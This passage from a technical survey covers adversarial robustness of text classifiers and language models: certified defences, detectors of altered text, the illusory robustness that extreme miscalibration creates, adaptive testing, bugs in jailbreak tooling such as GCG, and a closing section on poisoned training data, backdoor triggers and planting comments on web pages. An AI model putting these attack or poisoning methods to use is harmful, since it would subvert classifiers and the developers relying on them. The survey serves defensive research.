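| charming | +2.0 | pleasant (+1.2), cute (+0.8) | +0.8 |
| funny | +1.5 | amusing (+1.1) | +1.1 |
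| slow | −0.8 | sluggish (−1.4) | −1.4 |
| film | +0.1 | movie (0.0) | 0.0 |

The original total is 2.8. Each word contributes separately, so the lowest possible total comes from choosing the lowest-weight option for each word, which gives 0.8 + 1.1 − 1.4 + 0.0 = 0.5. This is positive, so checking nine weights proves that all 24 versions are positive. If the table also allowed "silly" (−0.2) for "funny", the lowest total would be −0.8, and the version with that total would be a successful attack. The method therefore certifies every safe text when the classifier is linear.

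A deeper network repeats the calculation at each layer. If a layer computes z = Σ aⱼxⱼ + b, and each xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, then z lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

μ = Σ aⱼ(lⱼ + uⱼ)/2 + b and r = Σ |aⱼ|(uⱼ − lⱼ)/2.

Jia and colleagues added rules for the other operations used in LSTMs and attention. For example, the minimum and maximum of the product of two intervals are among the four products of their endpoints.

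The intervals become too wide in a deep network. The earlier example had the embeddings (1.0, 0.5) for "film", (1.2, 0.6) for "movie" and (1.1, 0.9) for "picture". The method starts from the smallest box that contains all three, which also contains points such as (1.0, 0.9) that match no word. Suppose the first layer subtracts the first number from the second. The three words give −0.5, −0.6 and −0.2, a range of 0.4, but the formula gives −0.7 to −0.1, a range of 0.6. The next layer starts from this wider interval and again assumes that all its inputs can reach their extremes together. If each of BERT's 12 layers widened the interval by the same factor of 1.5, the final one would be about 130 times too wide. Attention makes this worse because it multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried the method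 on BERT and got no usable bound.

Huang and colleagues reduce the error at the start. They pass each version of the sentence with one change through the first layer before taking the minimum and maximum. In the example, this gives the correct range of −0.6 to −0.2. To allow for δ changes at once, they multiply the effect of each single change by δ. The resulting region contains every combination of δ changes, so the program doesn't have to list them.

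Even so, the intervals are nearly useless for an ordinary network, and developers have to train the network to keep them narrow. Jia and colleagues minimize

(1 − κ) · L(θ, x, y) + κ · U(θ, x, y),

where U is the upper limit that the intervals place on the loss over all of S(x), and κ sets how much weight it gets. They also train a layer that moves the word vectors so that synonyms fit into a small box. Without this layer, they could not certify more than 52.2% of the reviews they used for development. The table gives their results for a convolutional network on long film reviews.

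| Training | Clean accuracy | Under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The network trained with interval bounds has a robust accuracy between 74.2% and 75.0%, so even a perfect attack within this search space would lower the measured accuracy by less than a point. With data augmentation, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Training with interval bounds took two to four times as long as ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews then took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

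Training a network for certification lowers its accuracy on unaltered text. On film reviews, accuracy fell by eight points. On entailment, it fell from 83% to 79% for a simple network that adds up word vectors, and certified accuracy was 72.7%. The film-review network scored only 86% on its own training data, and it still fitted that data poorly when Jia and colleagues made it deeper or wider.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that interval training is most worth its lower clean accuracy when a review has too many versions for HotFlip to search well. When the attacker introduced typing errors, their network with interval training classified every version correctly for 73.1% of reviews, compared with 25.8% after adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was about five points lower (74.2% compared with 79.0%). When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, no review had more than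 5,136 versions, and adversarial training reached 74.6%, close to interval training's 76.5%.

### Voting over random synonyms

A simpler defence would give all synonyms the same vector, so that swapping them could not change the prediction. Jia and colleagues found that this merges far too many words, because synonyms have synonyms of their own. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

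*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomized smoothing to reduce the differences between synonyms without removing them. For each word, the method builds a set from the words connected to it by chains of synonyms, keeping at most the 100 nearest. It then makes many copies of a text, replaces every word in each copy with a random member of that word's set, classifies the copies and reports the most common label.

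Let g(X, c) be the share of copies of text X that get label c. If an attacker exchanges a word for a synonym, the copies draw from a different set, but the two sets mostly contain the same words. Let oᵢ be the smallest overlap, as a share, between the set for word i and the set for any of its allowed synonyms. If the attacker can change every word, no vote share can move by more than

Q = 1 − o₁ · o₂ · … · o_L,

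where L is the number of words. The prediction y is certified if

g(X, y) − g(X, y_B) − 2Q > 0,

where y_B is the label in second place. The 2 is there because an attack might take a share Q of the votes from the leader and give it to the runner-up.

If a text has ten replaceable words with an overlap of 95% each, Q is about 0.40, and the leading label must lead by more than 80 points, such as 91% to 9%. With 200 such words, Q would be almost 1 and no lead would be enough. Ye and colleagues can still certify long reviews because many words have no synonyms and because the members of a small group share exactly the same set. Their overlap is 1, so exchanging them does not change the vote.

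The size of the sets strongly affects accuracy. With a limit of 20 words per set, a convolutional network had 88.5% clean accuracy on long film reviews but only 65.6% certified accuracy, because the sets overlapped too little. With a limit of 100, clean accuracy was 88.1% and certified accuracy was 81.2%. With a limit of 1,000, the random copies contained so many unrelated words that clean accuracy fell to 67.5%.

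The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works for BERT, where it reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on long film reviews. Huang and colleagues used interval bounds to certify character-level networks against typing errors, so Ye and colleagues' claim that such bounds can't handle models that read characters or pieces of words, which Goyal and colleagues repeat in their survey, is too broad. Replacing whole words in such a model is harder to handle because a synonym can have a different number of characters, and then the positions no longer line up.

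These certificates are also statistical. The program estimates the vote shares from a sample of copies, running the model once on each, and a standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality) bounds the error. At 99% confidence, 100 copies determine a share to within about 16 points, and 10,000 copies to within 1.6 points.

Ye and colleagues compare their model's certified accuracy of 87.35% with the 20.1% accuracy that ordinary BERT kept under TextFooler, and conclude that their model's accuracy under attack can't fall below the certified figure. This is true only if the attacker takes replacements from their synonym table. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that their method, SAFER, kept 9.5% accuracy under TextFooler on long film reviews, slightly less than undefended BERT's 10.3%. TextFooler accepts words with a similarity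 as low as 0.7, while Ye and colleagues' table stops at 0.8, so many of TextFooler's replacements probably fell outside the guarantee. The two tests may also have differed in other ways, such as the number of copies.

### Hiding most of the words

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that a defender doesn't know which synonyms an attacker will choose. Their method, RanMASK, replaces most of the words at random with a mask token, classifies many such copies and takes a vote. The attacker may change a limited number of words into anything, including misspellings. If a copy hides all the changed words, it is identical to a copy of the original text with the same words masked, so it gets the same label.

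For a text of n words with k left visible, the share of copies that hide all d changed words is

C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A 20-word review has 190 pairs of words that could stay visible. If the attacker changes three words, 136 of the pairs avoid all three, so 71.6% of the copies are unaffected. The attack can influence at most the other 54 pairs, which means that the vote can shift by no more than 0.284. A label with more than 78.4% of the votes is then certain to keep its majority.

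RanMASK uses a less demanding condition. An attack can only take votes away from the correct label if that label had them. Let p be its share of the votes, Δ the 0.284 from above, and β the share of correct votes among the copies in which a changed position is visible. The correct label keeps its majority if

p − βΔ > 1/2.

The defender can't know β without knowing which words the attacker will change. *MaskPure* (2024), following Zeng and colleagues, assumes that β is about equal to p. With p = 0.72, this gives 0.515, and the text passes. But an attacker would probably change the words that convey the sentiment, and copies showing those words are more likely than average to be right. If β were 1, the result would be 0.436 and the text would fail, so a certificate that relies on this approximation is an estimate.

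Hiding more words protects against more changes but leaves the classifier less text. *MaskPure* reports that when RanMASK sorted news stories by topic with 40% of the words hidden, its accuracy was 96.2%, and over half of the stories kept the correct label whichever single word an attacker changed. With 90% hidden, accuracy was 91.1%, and over half kept the correct label whichever five words the attacker changed. Zeng and colleagues also report five words for news, but only two for one-sentence film reviews. A few visible words are often enough to recognize a sports story, whereas the sentiment of a review may depend on one word that most copies hide. When *CERT-ED* (2024) hid 95% of the words in long film reviews, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

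*RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank search results, where an attacker edits a document to raise its rank.

### Insertions, deletions and reordering

RanMASK compares two texts position by position. If an attacker inserts one word at the start of a 20-word review, every later word shifts one position, and its formula may count all of them as changed.

*Text-CRS* (2023) covers synonym substitution, insertion, deletion and reordering. It describes each operation as a combination of moving words and changing their embeddings. An insertion, for example, puts a new word into an empty slot at the end of the text and then moves it into place. The method adds random noise to the order of the words, to their embeddings, or to both, and derives for each operation a limit on how far the vote can shift. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison on long film reviews, Text-CRS kept 84.4%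 accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 22.0% for RanMASK. TextFooler only replaces words, so the comparison doesn't test the other three operations.

*CERT-ED* deletes random words, whereas RanMASK masks them. Suppose the program deletes each word with 90% probability and the attacker inserts three words. All three disappear from 0.9³ = 72.9% of the copies, which are then the same as if the attacker had inserted nothing. Any label's share of the vote can therefore shift by at most 27.1 percentage points. The same reasoning covers words that the attacker replaces or removes, so one certificate applies to any mixture of insertions, replacements and removals.

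On four of five datasets, *CERT-ED* had higher clean accuracy than RanMASK, and its certificates covered more altered texts. Results were mixed on the fifth, a set of news stories averaging only 38 words. A mask shows where a hidden word was, and *CERT-ED* suggests that this information matters more in a short text.

### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud limit how fast a network's output can change as the embeddings move. Their growth bound matrix M contains a limit on the derivative of each output i with respect to each input number j:

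|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every possible input x.

If an attack changes the input numbers by δⱼ, output i can move by at most Σ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. If every entry of M is 0.01 and a synonym shifts each of the 300 numbers in a word's vector by 0.05, one replacement moves the output by at most 0.15, and ten move it by at most 1.5. The prediction can't change if the correct label's score leads every other label's score by more than the sum of the maximum changes in the two scores. Training adds the sum of M's entries to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive to input changes.

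They worked out M for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer design that also carries a running state through the text. They tested the networks on long film reviews and Yahoo! Answers questions on ten topics. An LSTM that reads in both directions labelled 84.3% of the reviews correctly under a particle swarm attack, 8.8 points more than with the best of four other defences. Without an attack, its accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 89.1% after ordinary training. The S4 network gained less, and its accuracy was between 42.6% and 52.6% under three attacks. Training the LSTM took 25 seconds per epoch, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds.

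Bouri and Saoud call the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", but it is accuracy under one attack. Under PWWS, the same LSTM scored 76.8%. The main results don't include the number of texts that the bound itself certifies. They also report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler with BERT as the embedding layer, but their formulas cover only the smaller network that takes BERT's output as input. The formulas don't limit how much a changed word can alter BERT's vectors.

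Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. With Tᵢⱼₖ as these limits, output i can move by at most

Σ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

The first sum is already a valid limit, so adding the second, which is positive, can only loosen it, although the paper describes the resulting certificates as tighter. Second derivatives would help if the first sum used the network's actual derivatives at the given text instead of the largest possible ones. Penalizing T may still improve training, but the formula doesn't show that it does.

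They report their largest gain over the 2025 method for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers under the particle swarm attack, with 90.7% accuracy compared with 67.3%. However, the 67.3% is measured on 1,000 random test texts, while the 90.7% counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The last column of the table gives the new figures multiplied by clean accuracy, which makes them comparable with the older ones.

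| Network and dataset, particle swarm attack | Growth bound matrix | S-GBT as reported | S-GBT as a share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, film reviews | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! Answers | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| LSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

After this correction, S-GBT performs worse than the older method in all four rows. The same is true for the two other attacks in the study. Much of the difference comes from clean accuracy, which fell from 72.8% to 63.3% for the convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers.

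### Realistic changes and larger models

Every certificate depends on which changes are allowed, and these are hard to choose well. A narrow synonym table leaves out replacements that a real attacker would use, and no synonym table covers inserted phrases like those of Shao and colleagues. A wide table includes words that change the correct label, and training then teaches the model to ignore the difference. RanMASK needs no table, but a certificate against any two changed words also covers a change from "superb" to "dreadful", where keeping the same label would be wrong. For short reviews, certifying more word changes is therefore not always an improvement.

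The choice of synonym table also makes certified accuracies hard to compare across studies. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.45% on long film reviews, several points above the next best method in a comparison that included SAFER. Ye and colleagues had reported 87.35% for SAFER on the same dataset. A different synonym table could account for much of the gap between the two SAFER results.

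Randomized smoothing is the easiest of the methods above to apply to today's large language models, because it treats the model as a black box and its limits don't loosen with depth. It could certify a spam filter that works by prompting a commercial model. But a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each message would require 1,000 calls, and the model would have to give sensible answers with most of the words missing. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the top layer of BERT, a much smaller model, on randomly altered texts to prepare it for the vote.

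Free-text replies are harder to certify because two copies of a question rarely produce the same wording, and there may be no majority. A developer could instead certify a narrower property, such as whether a safety filter blocks the request. A vote can also combine answers based on separate retrieved passages, so that a few planted passages can't determine the result.

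## Detecting altered text and testing whether a defence holds

A developer who can't retrain a model, or can't run a thousand votes per message, can put a separate check in front of it. The check examines each incoming text and either flags it, so that the system can reject it or pass it to a person, or tries to undo the alteration. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that flagging is sometimes enough. A company that summarizes thousands of customer reviews can discard a suspicious one, because it only wants its customers' opinions.

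A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of ordinary texts that it flags. A stricter threshold for flagging text lowers both.

### Rare words

Synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) measured this on long film reviews that the genetic attack had altered to fool RoBERTa. A typical replaced word occurred about 665 times in the training data, and a typical substitute about 40 times. Models learn less about rare words, which may be why these substitutes mislead them.

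Their detector, FGWS, reverses the attacker's step. It takes every word in the text X that is rarer than a chosen threshold and looks up its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. If the most common of these is more common than the word itself, the program swaps it in. This gives a new text X′. If y is the label that the model gave to X, the program flags X when

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ,

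that is, when the model's confidence in y falls by more than γ.

For example, RoBERTa rated "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive. The PWWS attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the model rated the result negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS happened to restore both original words. The model's confidence in "negative" fell to about 0.1%, and FGWS flagged the text.

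On long film reviews, FGWS detected between 76.4% and 92.0% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack, with a false alarm rate of 9.3%. On one-sentence reviews it detected between 57.0% and 74.7%, with a false alarm rate of 11.4%.

An attacker who knows about FGWS can avoid rare words. Mozes and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments by allowing only substitutes as common as the original word. The attacks succeeded much less often because fewer substitutes were available. A detector can therefore limit an attacker even when the attacker knows how to evade it.

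### Unusual vectors and unstable predictions

Yoo and colleagues look for texts whose vectors lie in unusual places. They take the vector z that the classifier computes just before its final decision, and describe the training texts of each class by their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction. The probability density of a new text is then proportional to

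exp(−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

and the detector flags texts for which it is low. Suppose that the vectors of positive reviews typically vary by 3 in one direction and by 0.5 in another. A review that lies 2 from the mean is ordinary if the difference is in the first direction and very unusual if it is in the second.

BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, too many to estimate Σ reliably from the available texts. The method therefore keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most, and ignores outlying training texts. It needs no adversarial examples for training, but it needs the model's internal vectors, which customers of a commercial service can't see.

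*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only confidence scores from the victim model. It uses the part of ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, that was trained to identify which tokens another network had replaced. This task is close to finding an attacker's substitutions, so RTD-Guard uses the network without further training. It masks the five most suspicious tokens, and the victim model classifies the text with and without the masks. The detector flags the text if the confidence changes by more than 0.3 (a squared change above 0.09).

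An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in one news story, and BERT switched its classification from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. After masking, BERT again classified the story as science and technology, with 96% confidence.

An earlier detector masks the words with the largest gradients instead. In an ordinary review, those are often the words that convey the sentiment, so masking several of them changes the prediction and causes false alarms. The tokens that ELECTRA flags as odd in ordinary text are more often names and rare terms, which affect the label less.

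The table gives detection rates on long film reviews, from Zhu and colleagues, with every detector's threshold set to give 10% false alarms.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 43.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Word frequency (FGWS) | 84.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Unusual vectors (Yoo and colleagues) | 96.6% | 88.2% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
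| Deleting each word in turn | 97.6% | 92.5% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| Masking suspicious tokens (RTD-Guard) | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |

FGWS does worst against BAE, probably because BAE's masked language model tends to propose common words. RTD-Guard is fairly quick, taking 35.3 seconds to check 2,444 news stories, about four times as long as BERT needs to classify them once. The method that deletes each word in turn took 384.1 seconds.

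Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, mask words one at a time and measure how far the vector for the whole text moves. It moved about twice as far on average in adversarial texts (a cosine distance of 0.028, versus 0.014). This was true even when the masked words were chosen at random, so the instability doesn't seem to be confined to the altered words. Their detector masks the 20 words with the largest gradients, and a small LSTM learns from examples which patterns indicate an attack.

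The detector's accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8% across 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack. The paper reports accuracy of over 85%, which is true of the average but not of five of the combinations. It also describes the method as general across attacks, but the LSTM trained only on DeepWordBug's misspellings had an F1 score of 0.649 on BERT-Attack's substitutions. (F1 combines the share of adversarial texts that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.) A program that flags every text scores 0.667 if half of the test texts are adversarial.

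### Repairing the text

Once a program has found the suspicious words, it can try to restore the originals and classify the repaired text. When FGWS repaired long film reviews that PWWS had altered, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 41.0% to 75.4%, compared with 93.4% on the unaltered test set. Applying FGWS to unaltered reviews lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on long ones and 1.8 points on short ones, so mistaken repairs usually do little harm.

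DISP, a method from 2019, uses two networks based on BERT. One marks the tokens that look altered, and the other predicts the original tokens. It can also handle misspellings, but it has to learn from adversarial examples. DISP raised accuracy on the same PWWS reviews to 68.7%. In the example about the romantic comedy, it changed "a impertinent odoriferous" to "the little odoriferous", which made the label positive again even though the sentence was still wrong.

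Filling in the masked words matters less if the aim is only to detect an attack. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of RTD-Guard that replaced each mask with the most plausible word. On news stories, it detected 95.2% of the texts altered by BAE, compared with 98.1% when the masks stayed in place. For the other attacks, the two versions differed by less than a percentage point.

A paraphrase replaces the whole text, so the program doesn't need to find the altered words. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a large language model to write several paraphrases of a post, then average the classifier's scores over all the versions. Suppose an altered hateful post scores 0.2 and four paraphrases score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The average of the five scores is 0.64, and the system treats the post as harmful.

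The paper proves a lower limit on the chance of a correct decision, and this limit rises with the number of paraphrases. The proof assumes that the paraphrases keep the meaning and that the classifier is usually right about them. Either assumption can fail. A language model may soften an insult when rewriting it. In one of the paper's examples, an attack turns "I want to kill you" into "I would love to send you to heaven today", and a paraphrase of the second sentence could easily keep the euphemism that fooled the classifier.

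Chai and colleagues also combine several classifiers and initially give more weight to those whose scores vary little across paraphrases. Consistent scores can still be wrong, as when a classifier labels every post harmless, but training then adjusts the weights.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Researchers usually test detectors on about as many adversarial texts as ordinary ones, but hostile texts may be very rare on a real service. Suppose that a platform receives a million messages a day, that one in 10,000 is hostile, and that its detector finds 98% of the hostile ones with a false alarm rate of 2%. Each day, the detector would correctly flag 98 hostile messages and wrongly flag about 20,000 ordinary ones.

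| | Hostile | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 98 | 19,998 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 979,902 |

The detector flags 20,096 messages, and only 98 of them, about one in 205, are hostile. In general, if π is the share of hostile messages, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

A moderator who spent 30 seconds on each flag would need about 167 hours to review one day's flags. If the platform blocked flagged messages automatically, it would block about 200 ordinary messages for every attack it stopped. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the rate used in the table of detectors, about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

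Thresholds that allow fewer false alarms miss more attacks. At false alarm rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS detected between 33.6% and 90.0% of adversarial long reviews, depending on the attack and the threshold. Mozes and colleagues consider this detection rate useful and the number of false alarms acceptable. That may be right for a small set of reviews, but even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million unaltered messages.

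A false alarm does much less harm if the system repairs the flagged text and classifies it again than if it blocks the text. A service can also count flags by account. TextFooler sends over a thousand versions of a long review to the model, so an attacker who runs it against the live service may cause hundreds of flags. At a 2% false alarm rate, someone who posts 50 ordinary messages causes about one. Counting flags doesn't help against an attacker who prepares the text on a substitute model and sends it once.

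### How extreme confidence misleads an attack

A defence can also appear to work because it misdirects the attack used to test it. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) show in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* how easily this happens with attacks guided by the model's scores.

Take a classifier with two labels, and let g be the gap between their raw scores. The model's confidence in the leading label is

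1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature. Suppose that g is 4 for a review, and that deleting the word "perfect" reduces it to 3. The table shows what TextFooler observes when it tests how important the word is.

| Temperature in use | Confidence with the word | Confidence without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 1,000 | 0.50100 | 0.50075 | 0.00025 |

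At a temperature of 0.1, the difference is so small that it rounds to zero in the 32-bit numbers most models use. Unless a single change flips the label, the attack can't tell which words matter or which replacements work better, so it has little more to go on than an attacker who sees only labels. Dividing the raw scores by a positive number never changes which one is larger, so the model makes exactly the same errors as before. The same adversarial examples still exist, but the search can no longer use score changes to find them.

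Raina and colleagues tested how making DeBERTa extremely confident affects its measured accuracy under attack, using one-sentence film reviews. Under TextFooler, accuracy appeared to rise from 17.82% for the ordinary model to 54.35% for the extremely confident one. Under DeepWordBug, it appeared to rise from 20.11% to 65.60%. Under BAE, it rose only from 31.39% to 37.71%, so a test with BAE alone would have shown little of the effect.

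To expose the illusion, the tester recalibrates the model. Using a set of ordinary texts with known labels, the tester finds the temperature T_a that minimizes

−Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; T_a),

where P is the probability that the rescaled model gives to the correct label yᵢ of text xᵢ. This brings the confidence scores back into a sensible range. The tester then attacks the rescaled copy and tries the resulting texts on the original, unmodified model. In the table, all figures are for TextFooler.

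| Training or change to the model | Apparent accuracy under attack | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model made overconfident | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalization | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| PGD with gradient normalization | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| DDi-AT, an adversarial training method | 56.54% | 18.36% |

The researchers made the model overconfident on purpose only in the first row. In the other rows, the overconfidence came from gradient normalization, a training step that rescales each gradient to a standard length. Gradients normally shrink as a model becomes sure of the right answers, but normalization keeps the updates large, which probably explains why training keeps pushing the scores apart. DDi-AT includes this step by design, so a researcher could have published its 56.54% in good faith.

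Standard recalibration worked less well on models with extremely low confidence. After recalibration, one such model still had 31.52% accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which the attack was most effective, and accuracy fell to 21.98%. This search takes much longer because the tester has to repeat the attack at each temperature.

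Recalibration requires the raw scores. An outsider who sees only rounded probabilities may have to attack a substitute model. In a test on DDi-AT, this lowered accuracy less than recalibration did. Extreme confidence can therefore hinder some real attackers, but a developer could get a similar effect without retraining by hiding the scores.

### What this means for temperature-based defences

In Wang and Lin's benchmark, the best results came from training at a temperature of about 10. At that temperature, a model choosing between two labels needs a gap of about 46 between their raw scores to reach 99% confidence. At the usual temperature of 1, that gap gives the lower-scoring label a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Training at a high temperature can therefore produce the same extreme confidence that interfered with TextFooler in the tests on DeBERTa.

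Wang and Lin attribute the gains to softer predictions that counteract the illusion of robustness. But the predictions are softer only at the training temperature. Wang and Lin report running the attacks at their default settings and mention no recalibration, so readers can't tell from their figures whether robustness really improved or the attacks' search was disrupted.

Part of the improvement is probably real. Raina and colleagues, who proposed the defence, did recalibrate their models before testing them. DeBERTa trained at a temperature of 200 had an accuracy of 26.83% under TextFooler, compared with 18.79% for a model trained at the usual temperature and recalibrated in the same way. Under PWWS, the figures were 31.49% and 21.36%. Clean accuracy fell by one point. They suggest that the wider gap between the raw scores forces an attack to change more before the label flips.

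These gains of eight to ten points are much smaller than the rise from 6.59% to 41.63% that Wang and Lin measured for BERT on similar reviews. The models and temperatures differ, so the two results don't show how much of that rise was only apparent. Recalibrating Wang and Lin's models and repeating the attack would show whether the rise occurred because poor calibration disrupted the attack's search.

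### Attacks designed for the defence

Recalibration is a simple adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The tester identifies which part of an existing attack the defence interferes with and changes that part.

When testing a detector, an attack should count as successful only if the altered text both changes the label and passes the detector, and the search should aim for both from the start. Zhu and colleagues instead tested RTD-Guard on texts that attacks had already produced against BERT alone, so those attacks never had to get past the detector. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could run it on every candidate and discard the replacements it flags. The 98% detection rate doesn't measure how often that would work. Yoo and colleagues do consider an attacker who partly knows how their detector works.

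If a defence paraphrases text at random, the same text can pass once and fail the next time, so the attack should score each candidate by its average result over several runs.

Nasr and colleagues tested published defences for large language models and reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks overcame most of them.

One adaptive attack isn't enough to show that a defence holds, since the attack may be a poor one. The test should also include different kinds of attack, such as misspellings, synonyms and inserted phrases. The detector that was trained on DeepWordBug and then failed on BERT-Attack would have looked excellent in a test that used only misspellings.

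Researchers often choose attacks that are easy to run. Wang and Lin used TextFooler and TextBugger in 2025 partly because the TextAttack and OpenAttack libraries offered only attacks from 2020 or earlier. These attacks allow comparison with older studies, but a defence that resists them may fail against attacks that use today's language models to rewrite text.

A study should state how many queries each attack could make, because a defence that holds for 500 queries may fail after 5,000. It should also attack enough texts to keep the margin of error small. If accuracy under attack is 40%, the margin is about ten percentage points either way on a sample of 100 texts, and just over two on the 1,821 reviews in the SST-2 test set. Attacking full test sets, as Wang and Lin did, reduces this error, but strong attacks then need much more computation. People should also check a sample of the altered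 texts that fooled the model, to see whether the changes altered the correct label.

### Errors in the attack software

A bug that weakens an attack program makes any defence tested with it look stronger than it is. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a set of tools for testing chat models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. It corrects several errors in earlier tools, including some in how they handle tokens.

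As with Guo and colleagues' attack, the tokenizer may not reproduce the tokens that GCG selects. For example, if a prompt ends in "cat" and GCG adds the token "s", the tokenizer may join them into the single token "cats". Older tools checked only whether the added tokens stayed the same when tokenized separately, so they missed changes at the boundary. *AdversariaLLM* tokenizes the whole conversation together. In 3,000 runs of GCG, this ruled out 2% more candidates than the older check and affected 94% of the runs.

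This correction, together with others to spaces and to the markers that end a turn, raised the measured attack success rate by up to 28% on some models. The models, test prompts and attack method did not change. A developer using the older software could have credited a defence for attack failures that faulty tokenization caused.

Test programs often run several prompts of different lengths together to save time. This can also cause errors by changing the model's replies, even when its settings allow no randomness. With one version of Llama, the standard code for running prompts together gave the same 256-token reply as running a prompt alone only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the corrected code.

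*AdversariaLLM* also records the number of queries, the time and the computation for each attack, and separates the effort of finding a prompt from that of sampling replies. Some attacks put almost all their effort into one of the two. GCG spends a long time searching for a good prompt, while the Best-of-N attack makes small random changes and samples a great many replies, so comparing search time alone would make Best-of-N appear to take almost no effort.

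The tools include harmless prompts that look dangerous, to measure how often a model wrongly refuses. This rate is the chat model's equivalent of a false alarm rate, and without it a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. However, the tools are designed for defences that are part of the model, so anyone testing a separate detector or paraphraser has to connect it to the attack themselves.

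## Planted training data and hidden triggers

In the attacks described so far, the attacker searches for inputs that a trained model gets wrong. An attacker who can add to the training data, or who supplies the model, can instead choose an input in advance and train the model to respond to it wrongly.

The cruder aim is to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text after corrupting a share ε of it, and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matching clean models. The relative increase roughly followed a power law,

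Δ ≈ C · ε^a.

If the loss were smooth, the exponent a would be 2, because the loss is flat at its lowest point and moving the parameters by an amount proportional to ε raises it only in proportion to ε². The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but informative examples. Small amounts of such poison do little harm. For example, if corrupting 1% of the text raised perplexity by 5% and a were 1, corrupting 0.00016% would raise it by 0.0008%.

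A backdoor links a trigger to an output that the attacker has chosen. To plant one in a film-review classifier, an attacker could add a rare string to some negative reviews and label them positive. The classifier learns that the string means "positive" and handles other reviews as before. (The universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues exploit associations that a model has already learned from ordinary data.)

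Average error reveals almost nothing about a backdoor. If a share τ of the test texts contains the trigger, then

overall error = (1 − τ) · e + τ · e_t,

where e is the error on ordinary texts and e_t the error on texts with the trigger. With e at 5%, e_t at 100% and one trigger per million texts, the overall error is 5.0001%. A real test set probably doesn't contain the trigger at all, but the attacker can put it in every text they send.

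### Where planted material can enter

Developers train large language models on text from the public web. Earlier researchers showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia or buy expired web addresses that datasets still list. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, where anyone may be able to post. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. When they inserted their own comments into copies of those pages, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed a standard set of data filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

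0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

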